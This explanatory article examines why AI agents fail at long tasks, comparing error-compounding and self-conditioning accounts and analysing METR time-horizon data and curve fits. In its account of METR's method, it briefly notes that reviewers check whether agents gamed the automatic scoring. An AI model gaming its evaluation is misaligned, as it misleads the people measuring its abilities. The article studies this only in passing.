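# Error compounding and self-conditioning as explanations of why AI agents fail at long tasks

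## What are error compounding and self-conditioning, and where do their predictions differ?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It receives a task, picks an action (such as running a command, opening a web page or changing a line of code), reads the result, and picks another action, until it reports that it has finished or its budget runs out. Agents fail more often as tasks get longer, even when they could easily do each part of the task on its own.

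Error compounding explains failure at long tasks by arithmetic. If each step has a small chance of going wrong and no error gets repaired, the chance that every step goes right shrinks as the number of steps grows. Self-conditioning is a claim about model behavior, that a model makes more errors once its own earlier errors are in the text it reads. If compounding is the only cause, step 90 is as risky as step 1, and long tasks are hard only because they have more steps. Self-conditioning instead predicts that step 90 is riskier than step 1 in any run that already contains an error.

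A *step* is one unit of work that can be right or wrong. A *turn* is one exchange with the model and may contain several steps. The *history* is everything from earlier in the run that the model reads before its next step, including messages, its own actions and their results. An agent usually has no other memory of what it has done, so an earlier action can affect the next one only through the history or through changes it made to the outside world, such as a half-edited file. *Recovery* means noticing an earlier error and undoing its effect before the task ends.

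### A constant chance of error, multiplied

Suppose an agent gets each step right with the same probability p, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing a task of n steps is then pⁿ. With p = 0.99, the agent completes 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of hundred-step tasks and fewer than 1% of five-hundred-step tasks, even though its accuracy on each step stays the same throughout.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this relation round and ask how long a task can be before the success rate falls to some chosen level s. Setting pⁿ equal to s and taking logarithms gives

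n = ln(s) / ln(p).

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, the task length is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. For the same agent to succeed 80% of the time, tasks can be no longer than about 22 steps.

When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, ln(p) is approximately −(1 − p), so the length at 50% success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length. An agent that improves from 99% to 99.9% per step would appear to stagnate on a test of single steps, but its 50% length grows from 69 steps to about 693. Sinha and colleagues emphasize this effect and calculate the step accuracy a model needs as its 50% length doubles. It needs about 95.8% for 16 steps, 97.9% for 32, 98.9% for 64 and 99.5% for 128, so each doubling requires a smaller improvement than the one before. The formula thus predicts both low success on long tasks and, once the error rate is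 already low, rapid growth in the 50% length from small gains in accuracy.

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail, has a name for the quantity that this model holds fixed. The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next moment or step, given no failure so far. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compares an agent with a constant hazard rate to a radioactive atom. The atom's chance of decaying in the next minute does not depend on how long it has already lasted, and the agent's chance of failing at the next step does not depend on how far it has come. The task length at which such an agent succeeds half the time is its *half-life*. (Ord measures length by the time a skilled human would need, following the research organisation METR, and not by counting steps. The arithmetic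 is the same.)

Ord uses the constant-hazard model to explain why an agent that can do one day's work is less likely to complete two days' work. The agent has to get both days right, so if it has a 50% chance of success on each day, it has a 25% chance of completing both.

Sinha and colleagues note that the formula assumes every step in the task has the same chance of being correct, regardless of how other steps turn out. It also assumes the model does not correct itself, so any error means failure. They adopt both assumptions only for illustration, and they give reasons to doubt them in the rest of their paper.

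It helps to see how much work each assumption does. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the hazard rates at the first step, the second step and so on. The chance of a run with no errors at all is always

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

This holds for any process, whether or not its steps are independent, because each factor is conditional on every earlier step being correct. The product simplifies to pⁿ when the hazard rates are equal. What happens after a run's first error doesn't affect the probability of finishing without one, which matters a great deal for distinguishing compounding from self-conditioning.

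### LeCun's argument against language models

The formula is best known as an objection to language models in general. These models are *autoregressive*, meaning they produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, with each token depending on those before it. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of slides for a talk at MIT, Yann LeCun (2023) pictures all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If any given token has probability e of taking the text outside the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, concluded that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the fault. He proposed a system that uses a model of the world to predict the results of a sequence of actions, and searches for the sequence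 that best meets its objectives.

LeCun has continued to make this argument. The same slide appears in his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), and the trade news site PPC Land reports a September 2025 version in which the formula includes the words "assuming independence of errors".

The algebra of error compounding is sound, as Brando Miranda acknowledges in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), but he questions the assumptions that errors are equally likely at every position, that they are independent, and that a model cannot recover from one. He also calculates that, under these assumptions, the probability of an error-free output halves about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% per token, and about every 700 tokens at 0.1%.

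Language models write correct answers and working programs many times longer than seventy tokens, which is only a short paragraph, so either e is far below 1% or the models correct errors along the way. (A 5,000-token program that works half the time would imply an e of about 0.014%.) A small e does not refute the exponential shape, but it greatly weakens the claim that the models are "doomed". The formula limits length only for a given e, which developers can reduce.

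The argument's definition of e is also ambiguous. Suppose a model writes a wrong number but corrects it two lines later, and only the final answer counts. The wrong number can't have taken the text outside the tree of correct answers, since a correct answer followed. On that reading, e counts only the errors that no later text can correct, and "errors are unrecoverable" becomes true by definition. The argument then depends on whether the chance of a *fatal* error stays the same from one token to the next, which a formula cannot settle. If e instead counts every error, the formula leaves out recovery and will underestimate how often long answers are correct.

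Miranda proposes an alternative model that includes recovery. At each step, a run that is on track has a chance e of slipping off track, and a run that is off track has a chance r of getting back. The share of runs on track then settles at r / (e + r) instead of falling to zero. With a 1% chance of slipping and a 20% chance of getting back, that share is about 95%. With only a 5% chance of getting back, it is still 83%, whereas the formula without recovery gives 37% at step 100 and keeps falling. Recovery is easier when something outside the AI model can point out errors. Miranda's example is the type-checker of Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, which either accepts or rejects a proof step. He offers the two-state model as a hypothesis to fit against real success curves, so it does not establish how often real agents recover.

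### Errors that lead to more errors

The error-compounding explanation assumes that the error rate stays fixed. The idea that one error makes the next more likely, by contrast, comes from robotics and predates language-model agents.

In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert, using examples of situations the expert met and what the expert did in each. A good driver keeps to the middle of the road, for example, so a program learning to steer from that driver sees few examples of what to do when the car is pointing at a ditch. Even if it copies the driver almost perfectly, it will drift slightly at times. It then faces a view that the examples hardly covered, so it is more likely to steer wrongly again.

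*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the size of the effect, which Ross and Bagnell had worked out in an earlier paper. Let ε be the program's error rate in the situations the *expert* meets. If that rate held throughout a task of T steps, the program would make about Tε errors. It can make as many as T²ε, because its own errors carry it into situations where ε no longer describes its error rate. This worst case, which grows with the square of the task length, does occur on some problems.

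*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) derives the square informally. The chance that the first error falls at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). Suppose the program gets every step wrong after that. The expected number of lost steps is then the sum, over every t, of that chance times the number of steps from t to the end. For ε = 1%, this comes to about 0.5 lost steps in a ten-step task, 2.0 in a twenty-step task and 37 in a hundred-step task, compared with 0.1, 0.2 and 1 if errors stayed isolated. Doubling the length of a short task therefore nearly quadruples the loss. The growth slows for longer tasks only because a program cannot lose more steps than the task has.

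Up to the first error, this is the compounding model unchanged. All the extra damage comes afterwards.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, that changes what the program trains on. The program acts, and the expert then labels the situations it reached, including those its errors led to, with the right action. These examples go into the training set and the cycle repeats. The number of errors can then grow roughly in line with T rather than with its square, provided the expert could get back to normal within a few steps from the situations the errors lead to. If a single wrong action can spoil everything that comes after it, the guarantee is no better than that of plain copying. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* reaches a similar conclusion for the worst case.

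Language models have a version of the same problem, called *exposure bias*. During most of its training, a model predicts the next token of text that somebody else wrote. It gets much less practice at continuing its own output, mistakes included, which it has to do when it generates text. Ross and colleagues describe an early example of this mismatch, from Kääriäinen in 2006, in which a program learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item but at test time receives its own previous guess. At an error rate of 1%, their formula for the example gives about 29 expected errors over a hundred items, whereas multiplying the error rate by the number of items gives one. For language models, Sinha and colleagues credit a 2015 paper by Ranzato and others with proposing reinforcement learning as a way to teach a model to correct the mistakes in its earlier output instead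 of adding to them.

### Continuing a pattern of error

Sinha and colleagues, who introduced the term "self-conditioning" for agents working over many turns, call it similar to exposure bias, but the proposed mechanisms differ enough to treat the two separately. In the imitation-learning account, the program does badly after an error because the situation is unfamiliar, whereas in self-conditioning the model does badly because it can read its history easily and continues the pattern it finds there, errors included.

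Sinha and colleagues tie self-conditioning to in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A model shown a few sums with correct answers will tend to answer the next one correctly and in the same format, because it produces a likely continuation of whatever text it has. On this view, the same useful tendency may lead an agent to make another error when its history contains several wrong sums, because those also serve as examples.

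Unfamiliar situations and a tendency to continue patterns can both explain the same model's failures, since a history full of its own errors is probably both unusual *and* suggestive of more errors. But the two explanations predict different results if someone edits the history. For example, an agent might run bad commands that leave a directory of files in a mess, and someone might then delete every trace of those commands from its history without changing the files. If the agent was struggling because its situation was strange, it will keep struggling, since the files are as strange as before, but if it was struggling because it was reading a string of bad commands, it should do better.

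An earlier error that carries forward can be mistaken for self-conditioning. Suppose an agent keeps a running total that should be 60, but it has written 57. If it then adds 4 and writes 61, the total is wrong but the step is correct. Sinha and colleagues therefore define *step accuracy* as the share of updates from one state to the next that are correct, whether or not the earlier state was. *Turn accuracy* is the same measure for a whole turn, and *task accuracy* is the share of runs with no mistakes. If every wrong total counted as a new error, a single early mistake would look like a collapse in performance, and any agent would seem to self-condition.

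The error rate can also rise because the history is long, even when it contains no errors. This is called *long-context degradation*. In a real run, its effect is hard to separate from that of earlier errors, because later steps have both longer histories and more errors before them. Experimenters can separate the two by writing the history themselves, keeping its length fixed while varying the number of wrong answers in it. Sinha and colleagues did this with a running-total task and report evidence that both history length and earlier errors raise the error rate.

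### The same agent with and without self-conditioning

Comparing two hypothetical agents on a 100-step task shows what self-conditioning does and doesn't change. The first agent has a 1% error rate at every step. The second also starts at 1%, but after its first error its rate rises to 5% and stays there.

Both agents have a 36.6% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of completing all 100 steps without an error. The second agent's error rate rises only after it has made an error, so the higher rate doesn't affect this chance.

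The two agents differ in nearly every other way. The first makes an average of 1.0 errors per run, and the second makes about 2.5. At step 100, the first agent's error rate is still 1%. The second agent's rate averages about 3.5% across runs, because 63% of its runs already contain an error and have a 5% error rate, while the other 37% are still at 1%. If the task fails only at the third error, the first agent succeeds about 92% of the time and the second about 56%.

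Where the first error ends the task, self-conditioning cannot affect the success rate, because it only raises the error rate after an error has occurred. Even if the error rate rose to 50% after the first error, the success curve (the share of tasks completed, plotted against their length) would not change. A success curve that closely follows pⁿ is therefore not evidence against self-conditioning. Long-context degradation would lower the curve, because it also raises the error rate in runs that have had no errors so far.

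Self-conditioning can affect success only in tasks that an agent can still complete after making an error, which presumably includes much of agent work. A mistyped command or a wrong guess at a file name wastes a step or two without ruining the task, but it stays in the history. On the self-conditioning account, each such error makes further errors more likely, including ones that would make the task fail.

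Even then, we can't distinguish the two explanations by success rate alone. An agent with a constant error rate of 2.43% would also succeed about 56% of the time on a task that tolerates two errors, and it would make about 2.4 errors per run, almost the same number as the self-conditioning agent. The two agents differ in how their errors are distributed across runs.

| Errors in 100 steps | Constant 1% | 1%, then 5% after any error | Constant 2.43% |
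|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 36.6% | 8.5% |
| One | 37.0% | 9.0% | 21.3% |
| Two | 18.5% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Three or more | 7.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |

Under self-conditioning, errors cluster in certain runs. More than a third of runs have no errors, nearly half have many, and few fall in between. With a constant error rate of 2.43%, the same number of errors is spread more evenly across runs, and error-free runs are rare. Anyone with step-by-step records of many runs could check for this clustering, but finding it would not prove self-conditioning. Errors also cluster when some tasks are harder than others, because easy tasks produce error-free runs and hard tasks produce errors from the start, even if one error doesn't make the next more likely.

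### What happens when somebody intervenes

To get past that problem, an experimenter has to change something, such as the history, and measure the error rate of later steps. *Cleaning* the history means replacing its wrong answers with right ones while keeping its length. *Cutting* it means dropping the older turns. Cleaning is the better test because cutting also shortens the text, which would reduce long-context degradation as well. Cutting can also hurt performance if the agent needed something in the dropped turns.

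Under either explanation, a larger model should make fewer errors per step. Only self-conditioning predicts that the model's error rate will be higher after a history with errors in it than after a clean one. Nothing in the mechanism suggests that this gap should close as models grow, and it might even widen if larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context.

Recovery is the least tidy of the four. Undoing an error in the world does not remove it from the history. Go back to the two-state model, with a 20% chance per step of getting back on track. With a slip rate of 1%, the share of runs on track settled at 95%. If one past error has raised the slip rate to 5% for good, because the record of it is still there to read, the share settles at 80%. Better recovery helps both agents and leaves the self-conditioning one behind. (That assumes a repaired error in the history does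 as much damage as an unrepaired one. It may not. A history in which errors get noticed and fixed is also a pattern, and a model might continue that one instead.)

| Change | Error compounding alone | Self-conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the history, same length | Error rate of later steps stays the same | Error rate falls back to its level in error-free runs |
| Cut the history | No change, unless the agent needed what went | Error rate falls as old errors drop out of view |
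| Enlarge the model | Fewer errors per step; the rate stays flat within a run | Fewer first errors; the rate still rises after one |
| Improve recovery | Success levels off with task length instead of falling towards zero | Success also improves, but by less while the errors stay in the history |

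## Does a constant failure rate fit METR's data?

In May 2025, Ord found that the constant-hazard model fitted measurements by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, reasonably well. He gave the model up nine months later, after someone else had refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve. Knowing what METR measures, and how precisely, helps in judging either result.

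### How METR builds a success curve

METR described its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues. The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR created 66 shorter tasks itself and took the rest from two benchmarks, HCAST and RE-Bench.

A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. The professionals start without background on the project,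 so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

An agent then attempts every task six times, within limits on tokens and time. (Earlier models got about eight attempts per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.) A program scores each attempt as a success or a failure, and human reviewers check attempts in which the agent may have gamed the scoring.

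Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success to nearly zero. It fits the curve to the *logarithm* of task length, so the difference between one minute and two counts for as much as the difference between one hour and two. In terms of the length itself, t, the curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^β).

T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the agent succeeds half the time. The slope β determines how sharply the success rate drops as tasks get longer. With a large β, it falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero over a narrow range of task lengths. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve. Statisticians call the curve *log-logistic* because it looks like an ordinary logistic curve only when time is on a logarithmic scale.

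A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. An agent's odds of success also vary among tasks of that length, rather than being even on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded at every attempt on about a third of the tasks, failed at every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

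### Where the horizons stand in 2026

METR's estimates of the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023) to 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The 2025 paper estimated that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

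The re-estimate used a larger set of tasks, and some horizons changed substantially. GPT-5's rose from about 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model was the same. Horizons from different versions of the suite therefore aren't directly comparable.

Estimates for the longest horizons are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 hours to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who had joined METR by then, gives two reasons in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* for not taking the 12-hour estimate literally. The suite has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. Lee adds that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the results give little basis for an upper bound on its ability. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely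 noisy, we really mean it". *How to game the METR plot*, an earlier critique, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably.

The fitting procedure has also become a source of error. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization (a penalty that keeps a fitted curve's parameters from becoming extreme), which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR (2026) warns in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that results become more sensitive to such modelling choices as models approach the limit of the task suite. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

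METR's November 2026 assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and the re-analyses of the curve's shape all used older data.

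METR's tasks also differ from real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph shows almost nothing about AI's effect on real jobs, partly because of differences that METR itself lists. A program can score every task, none involves other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few penalize a single mistake. METR also reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

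Witkin's criticism applies to forecasts about real jobs. Clean tasks with automatic scoring can still help answer the narrower question of what shape the success curve has.

### Ord's half-life

In Ord's model the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, and the success curve is an exponential:

success rate = 0.5^(t / T₅₀).

If the failure rate is constant, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 80% of 20-minute tasks would complete 64% of 40-minute tasks and 41% of 80-minute tasks.

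Multiplying the chances of success on equal, independent subtasks gives an exponential curve, but Ord points out that the subtasks don't have to be equal. The curve must be exponential if an agent's chance of completing a task equals its chance of completing all of a set of shorter tasks with the same total length, however that time is divided. For example, its chance on a 60-minute task would equal its chance of completing six 10-minute tasks, or one 20-minute task and forty 1-minute tasks.

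It is a substantial assumption that the stages of a task in METR's suite succeed or fail independently. METR wants tasks that can't be trivially split into independent pieces, and its example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. In a task like that, success at one stage may well affect the odds of success at the next.

The exponential curve has only one parameter, so it fixes the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon at ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.322. METR's two-parameter curve lets the ratio vary. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, METR estimated 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25. The exponential curve would put the 80% horizon at 19 minutes. Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

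He also drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. These fitted some agents better than METR's own curves did and others worse, but overall the two fitted about equally well. Since the exponential is the simplest survival curve, he considered it more likely than METR's curve before taking the data into account.

Ord inferred from the fit that long tasks probably consist of many sequential subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that current agents are therefore not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He called this evidence indirect, and it is quite weak on recovery, because METR's score records only whether an attempt succeeded, not whether the agent made errors and fixed them. An agent could recover from nine out of ten errors and its success rate would still fall exponentially with task length, as long as the errors it didn't recover from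 occurred at a constant rate.

Ord wrote that something *like* a constant failure rate appeared to be roughly true. He said he didn't know whether it held on other tasks, and that someone should compare the curves with formal statistics.

Ord also looked at the people who did METR's tasks. They succeeded about 50% of the time on 90-minute tasks. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would fall to 25% at three hours, 12.5% at six and about 6% at twelve, but it was still above 20% at twelve hours. Perhaps people are better at correcting failed subtasks. Ord pointed out, though, that the human curve combines people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant hazard rate, the weaker ones would account for a shrinking share of the successes as tasks got longer, and the combined curve would flatten.

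### The clock runs in human minutes

It is easy to slip from Ord's *human* minutes into a claim about agent steps, and the two can differ a great deal.

In Ord's model, an agent with a one-hour half-life has a 50% chance of completing any task that takes a person an hour, whether the agent needs 10 steps or 200. If any error is fatal, that means an error rate of 6.7% per step for the 10-step task and 0.35% for the 200-step task. A constant failure rate per human minute matches a constant rate per step only if agents take about the same number of steps for each minute of human time.

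If the number of steps instead grows more slowly than human time t, say in proportion to t^0.6, then doubling a task's length adds only about 52% more steps. An agent with a constant error rate per step would then have a success curve that falls more slowly than an exponential at long lengths, and its hazard rate per human minute would fall as tasks got longer. Results that depart from Ord's curve could therefore still be consistent with error compounding.

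### A refit with a falling hazard rate

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton did much of the statistical work that Ord had asked for. He fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis that includes the exponential as a special case. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

success rate = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)^κ).

When the fitted shape κ is 1, this is Ord's curve. The hazard rate rises with time when κ is above 1 and falls when κ is below 1. At κ = 0.6, each doubling of the time survived reduces the hazard rate by about 24%.

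Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model he tested, with values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. He took the values below 1 as a sign that agents overcome problems as they go, rather than simply piling up errors until they fail. He found no clear link between κ and model size. Larger models had a lower hazard rate throughout, but it declined over time in much the same way as it did for smaller models.

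This agrees with Ord's earlier observation that METR's 50% and 80% horizons had nearly identical doubling times, 212 and 213 days. In the web version of his 2025 paper, he explains that if the hazard rate falls by some factor at all times, every horizon grows by that factor, whatever the curve's shape. The matching trends are therefore expected if models improve by lowering the whole hazard rate, and are not a reason to prefer a constant rate over a varying one.

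In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord says Hamilton's results persuaded him because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have convinced him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it contains.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models all attempted the same tasks. Any error in METR's human time for a task therefore affects every model's results. Random errors in these times weaken the measured relation between task length and success, which flattens the fitted curves and lowers every κ. Ord's first paper noted that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would have the same effect. The data are evidence against a simple exponential curve over the whole suite, but much weaker evidence that an agent's failure rate falls as it works through any particular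 task.

Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A lower κ would produce this pattern, so Ord had expected the model's κ to be closer to the human value. Hamilton's fit instead gave it a κ like that of other AI models, and put its other parameter, which sets the overall level of the hazard rate, near the human value. Ord had no explanation beyond the noise in any single model's data. METR's regularization mistake, which it corrected a month later, might account for some of the discrepancy if Hamilton's fit didn't have the same mistake.

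Hamilton also could not show that the Weibull curve was better than METR's log-logistic curve. Each fitted best for 7 of the 14 language models, and a combined analysis slightly favored METR's. Ord still slightly prefers the Weibull because he considers it more plausible before looking at the data. Under METR's curve, the hazard rate falls from the start if the slope β is 1 or less, and rises for a while before falling if β is greater. Both curves therefore suggest that the hazard rate falls on long tasks.

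### What the choice of curve decides

The three curves can have the same 50% horizon and still predict very different success rates at other task lengths. The table shows this for an agent with a 60-minute 50% horizon, using κ = 0.6 for the Weibull curve and β = 0.8 for the log-logistic.

| | Exponential | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 11 minutes |
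| 90% horizon | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Success on 2-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 25% |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 0.4% | 9% | 16% |

Compared with a constant hazard rate, a falling one makes success more likely on long tasks but less likely on short ones. On eight-hour tasks, the Weibull agent succeeds more than twenty times as often as the exponential agent. But at 99% reliability, the exponential agent can handle tasks of nearly a minute, while the Weibull agent can handle only tasks of about three seconds.

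The choice of curve also changes forecasts. With the exponential curve and a seven-month doubling time, Ord calculated that the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With the Weibull curve in the table, the delay is about six years, and with the log-logistic it is nearly five. Faster doubling shortens all three delays, and with a four-month doubling time the Weibull delay is about three and a half years.

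The two best-fitting curves can differ by more than they do here. Ord reports that, with the values Hamilton fitted, the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic one. He concludes that the 99% horizons are very uncertain, and that much useful work needs reliability of around 99%.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, and the table suggests why one would be hard to measure. On 12-second tasks, the three agents would fail about 0.2%, 2.2% and 1% of the time. Telling the last two apart would take several hundred separate tasks, each only seconds long, and ten broken tasks could hide the difference. METR similarly says that it would need many more very short tasks, and that reliable human times for these are hard to get.

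The Weibull curve may describe tasks of minutes and hours well enough, but for people at least, it can't be right about very short ones. With the human κ of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, it implies that skilled people reach 99% reliability only on tasks shorter than about 0.06 seconds, and no real task is that short.

### The 80% horizons of newer models

Ord originally predicted that the 80% horizon would be 0.322 times the 50% horizon, which is simple to check. These are METR's estimates as of late February 2026, all made on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite and before the regularization fix.

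| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | about 0.15 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 minutes | 29 seconds | about 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 0.07 |

All three ratios are far below 0.322, though METR rounds the 4-minute figures, so the first two could be slightly higher or lower. The fix lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to about 12 hours. To match the exponential curve, its 80% horizon would then have to be nearly four hours, more than three times the February estimate.

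The ratios depend more on METR's method than they appear to. METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve, so their ratio depends only on the slope β. In a January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it completes only 20% of the time, because the curve flattens to fit the new successes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so its low ratio may come partly from those successes and be weak evidence of how often it fails at hour-long tasks.

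Data from outside METR's suite avoid that problem but have others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. In October 2026, they succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. The longer tasks take about twice as long, so a constant hazard rate predicts a success rate of 0.46 squared, or 21%, on them. In March, the agents succeeded at 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, for which a constant hazard rate predicts 5%. In both months, success fell much more slowly with task length than Ord's model predicts, and a Weibull curve through either month's two points would have a κ of about 0.45.

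Agents do worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. An exponential curve through the October figure for two-to-four-hour tasks predicts an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), puts it at 16 minutes for OpenAI, even after adjusting in the agents' favor for ambiguous or unsolvable requests, and at about nine minutes for Google.

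The lengths in OpenAI's data are estimates, and the tasks are whatever researchers gave their agents, so the two groups may differ in more than length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving. Mixing kinds of work with such different success rates could flatten the curve even if the hazard rate stayed constant within each task.

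## Can success curves show how risk changes within a single task?

METR doesn't score agents partway through a task, so Hamilton and Ord estimated how the hazard rate changes with time by comparing success on tasks of different lengths. Their estimate of the risk in an agent's second hour comes from comparing one-hour tasks with a separate set of two-hour tasks. A hazard rate that falls with task length may therefore reflect differences between the tasks, even if the risk stays constant during each one.

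### A falling curve made of constant risks

Suppose a suite has tasks of every length, and at each length half the tasks are hard and half are easy. The agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on the hard tasks and 1,000 minutes on the easy ones. No task gets safer or riskier as the agent works on it. For tasks of length t, in minutes, the overall success rate is

½ × 0.5^(t/10) + ½ × 0.5^(t/1000).

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success overall | Share of successes lost since the row above |
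|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% | |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 99% | 75% | 25% |
| 20 minutes | 25% | 99% | 62% | 17% |
| 30 minutes | 13% | 98% | 55% | 11% |
| 40 minutes | 6% | 97% | 52% | 6% |

The losses shrink because hard tasks make up a smaller share of the successes as tasks get longer, falling from a third of the ten-minute tasks that the agent completes to only 6% of the forty-minute ones. A Weibull curve through the 10-minute and 40-minute points has a κ of about 0.59, close to the lowest values Hamilton found for leading models. Applied to single tasks, that κ would imply that the agent overcomes its problems as it goes, which doesn't happen in any task in the suite.

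Ord anticipated this in his 2025 paper, in the footnote warning about mixing easy and hard tasks. He wrote that each task could still have a constant hazard rate, even though the aggregate would not show it.

### How much METR's tasks differ

The effect requires *task heterogeneity*, meaning differences in difficulty between tasks that take humans the same time. METR's suite has a lot of it. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, analyzed the suite with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together, treating AI models as the students and METR's tasks as the questions. Moss split each task's difficulty into a part that human time predicts and a remainder that it doesn't. Increasing the remainder by one standard deviation raises a task's difficulty as much as multiplying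 its human time by about 4.7. A ten-minute task that is one standard deviation harder than usual is therefore as hard for an AI model as an average 47-minute task, and one that is two standard deviations harder is about as hard as an average task of nearly four hours.

Tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty that "the 80% horizon" can mean two very different things. Moss estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% chance of completing a task of *average* difficulty if the task takes a human 21 minutes. For a task picked at random from all those of the same length, the 80% horizon is about 48 seconds, because the hardest tasks pull the average success rate down. METR's own figure is 15 minutes.

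Thomas Kwa of METR replied to the post that METR's method is closer to the random-task definition, since it fits the curve to every attempt on every task. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, also replied. He had built a similar model whose 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's. He suspected that Moss's spread was too wide because it included errors in the human times. He said that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had a time from a person who had finished the task.

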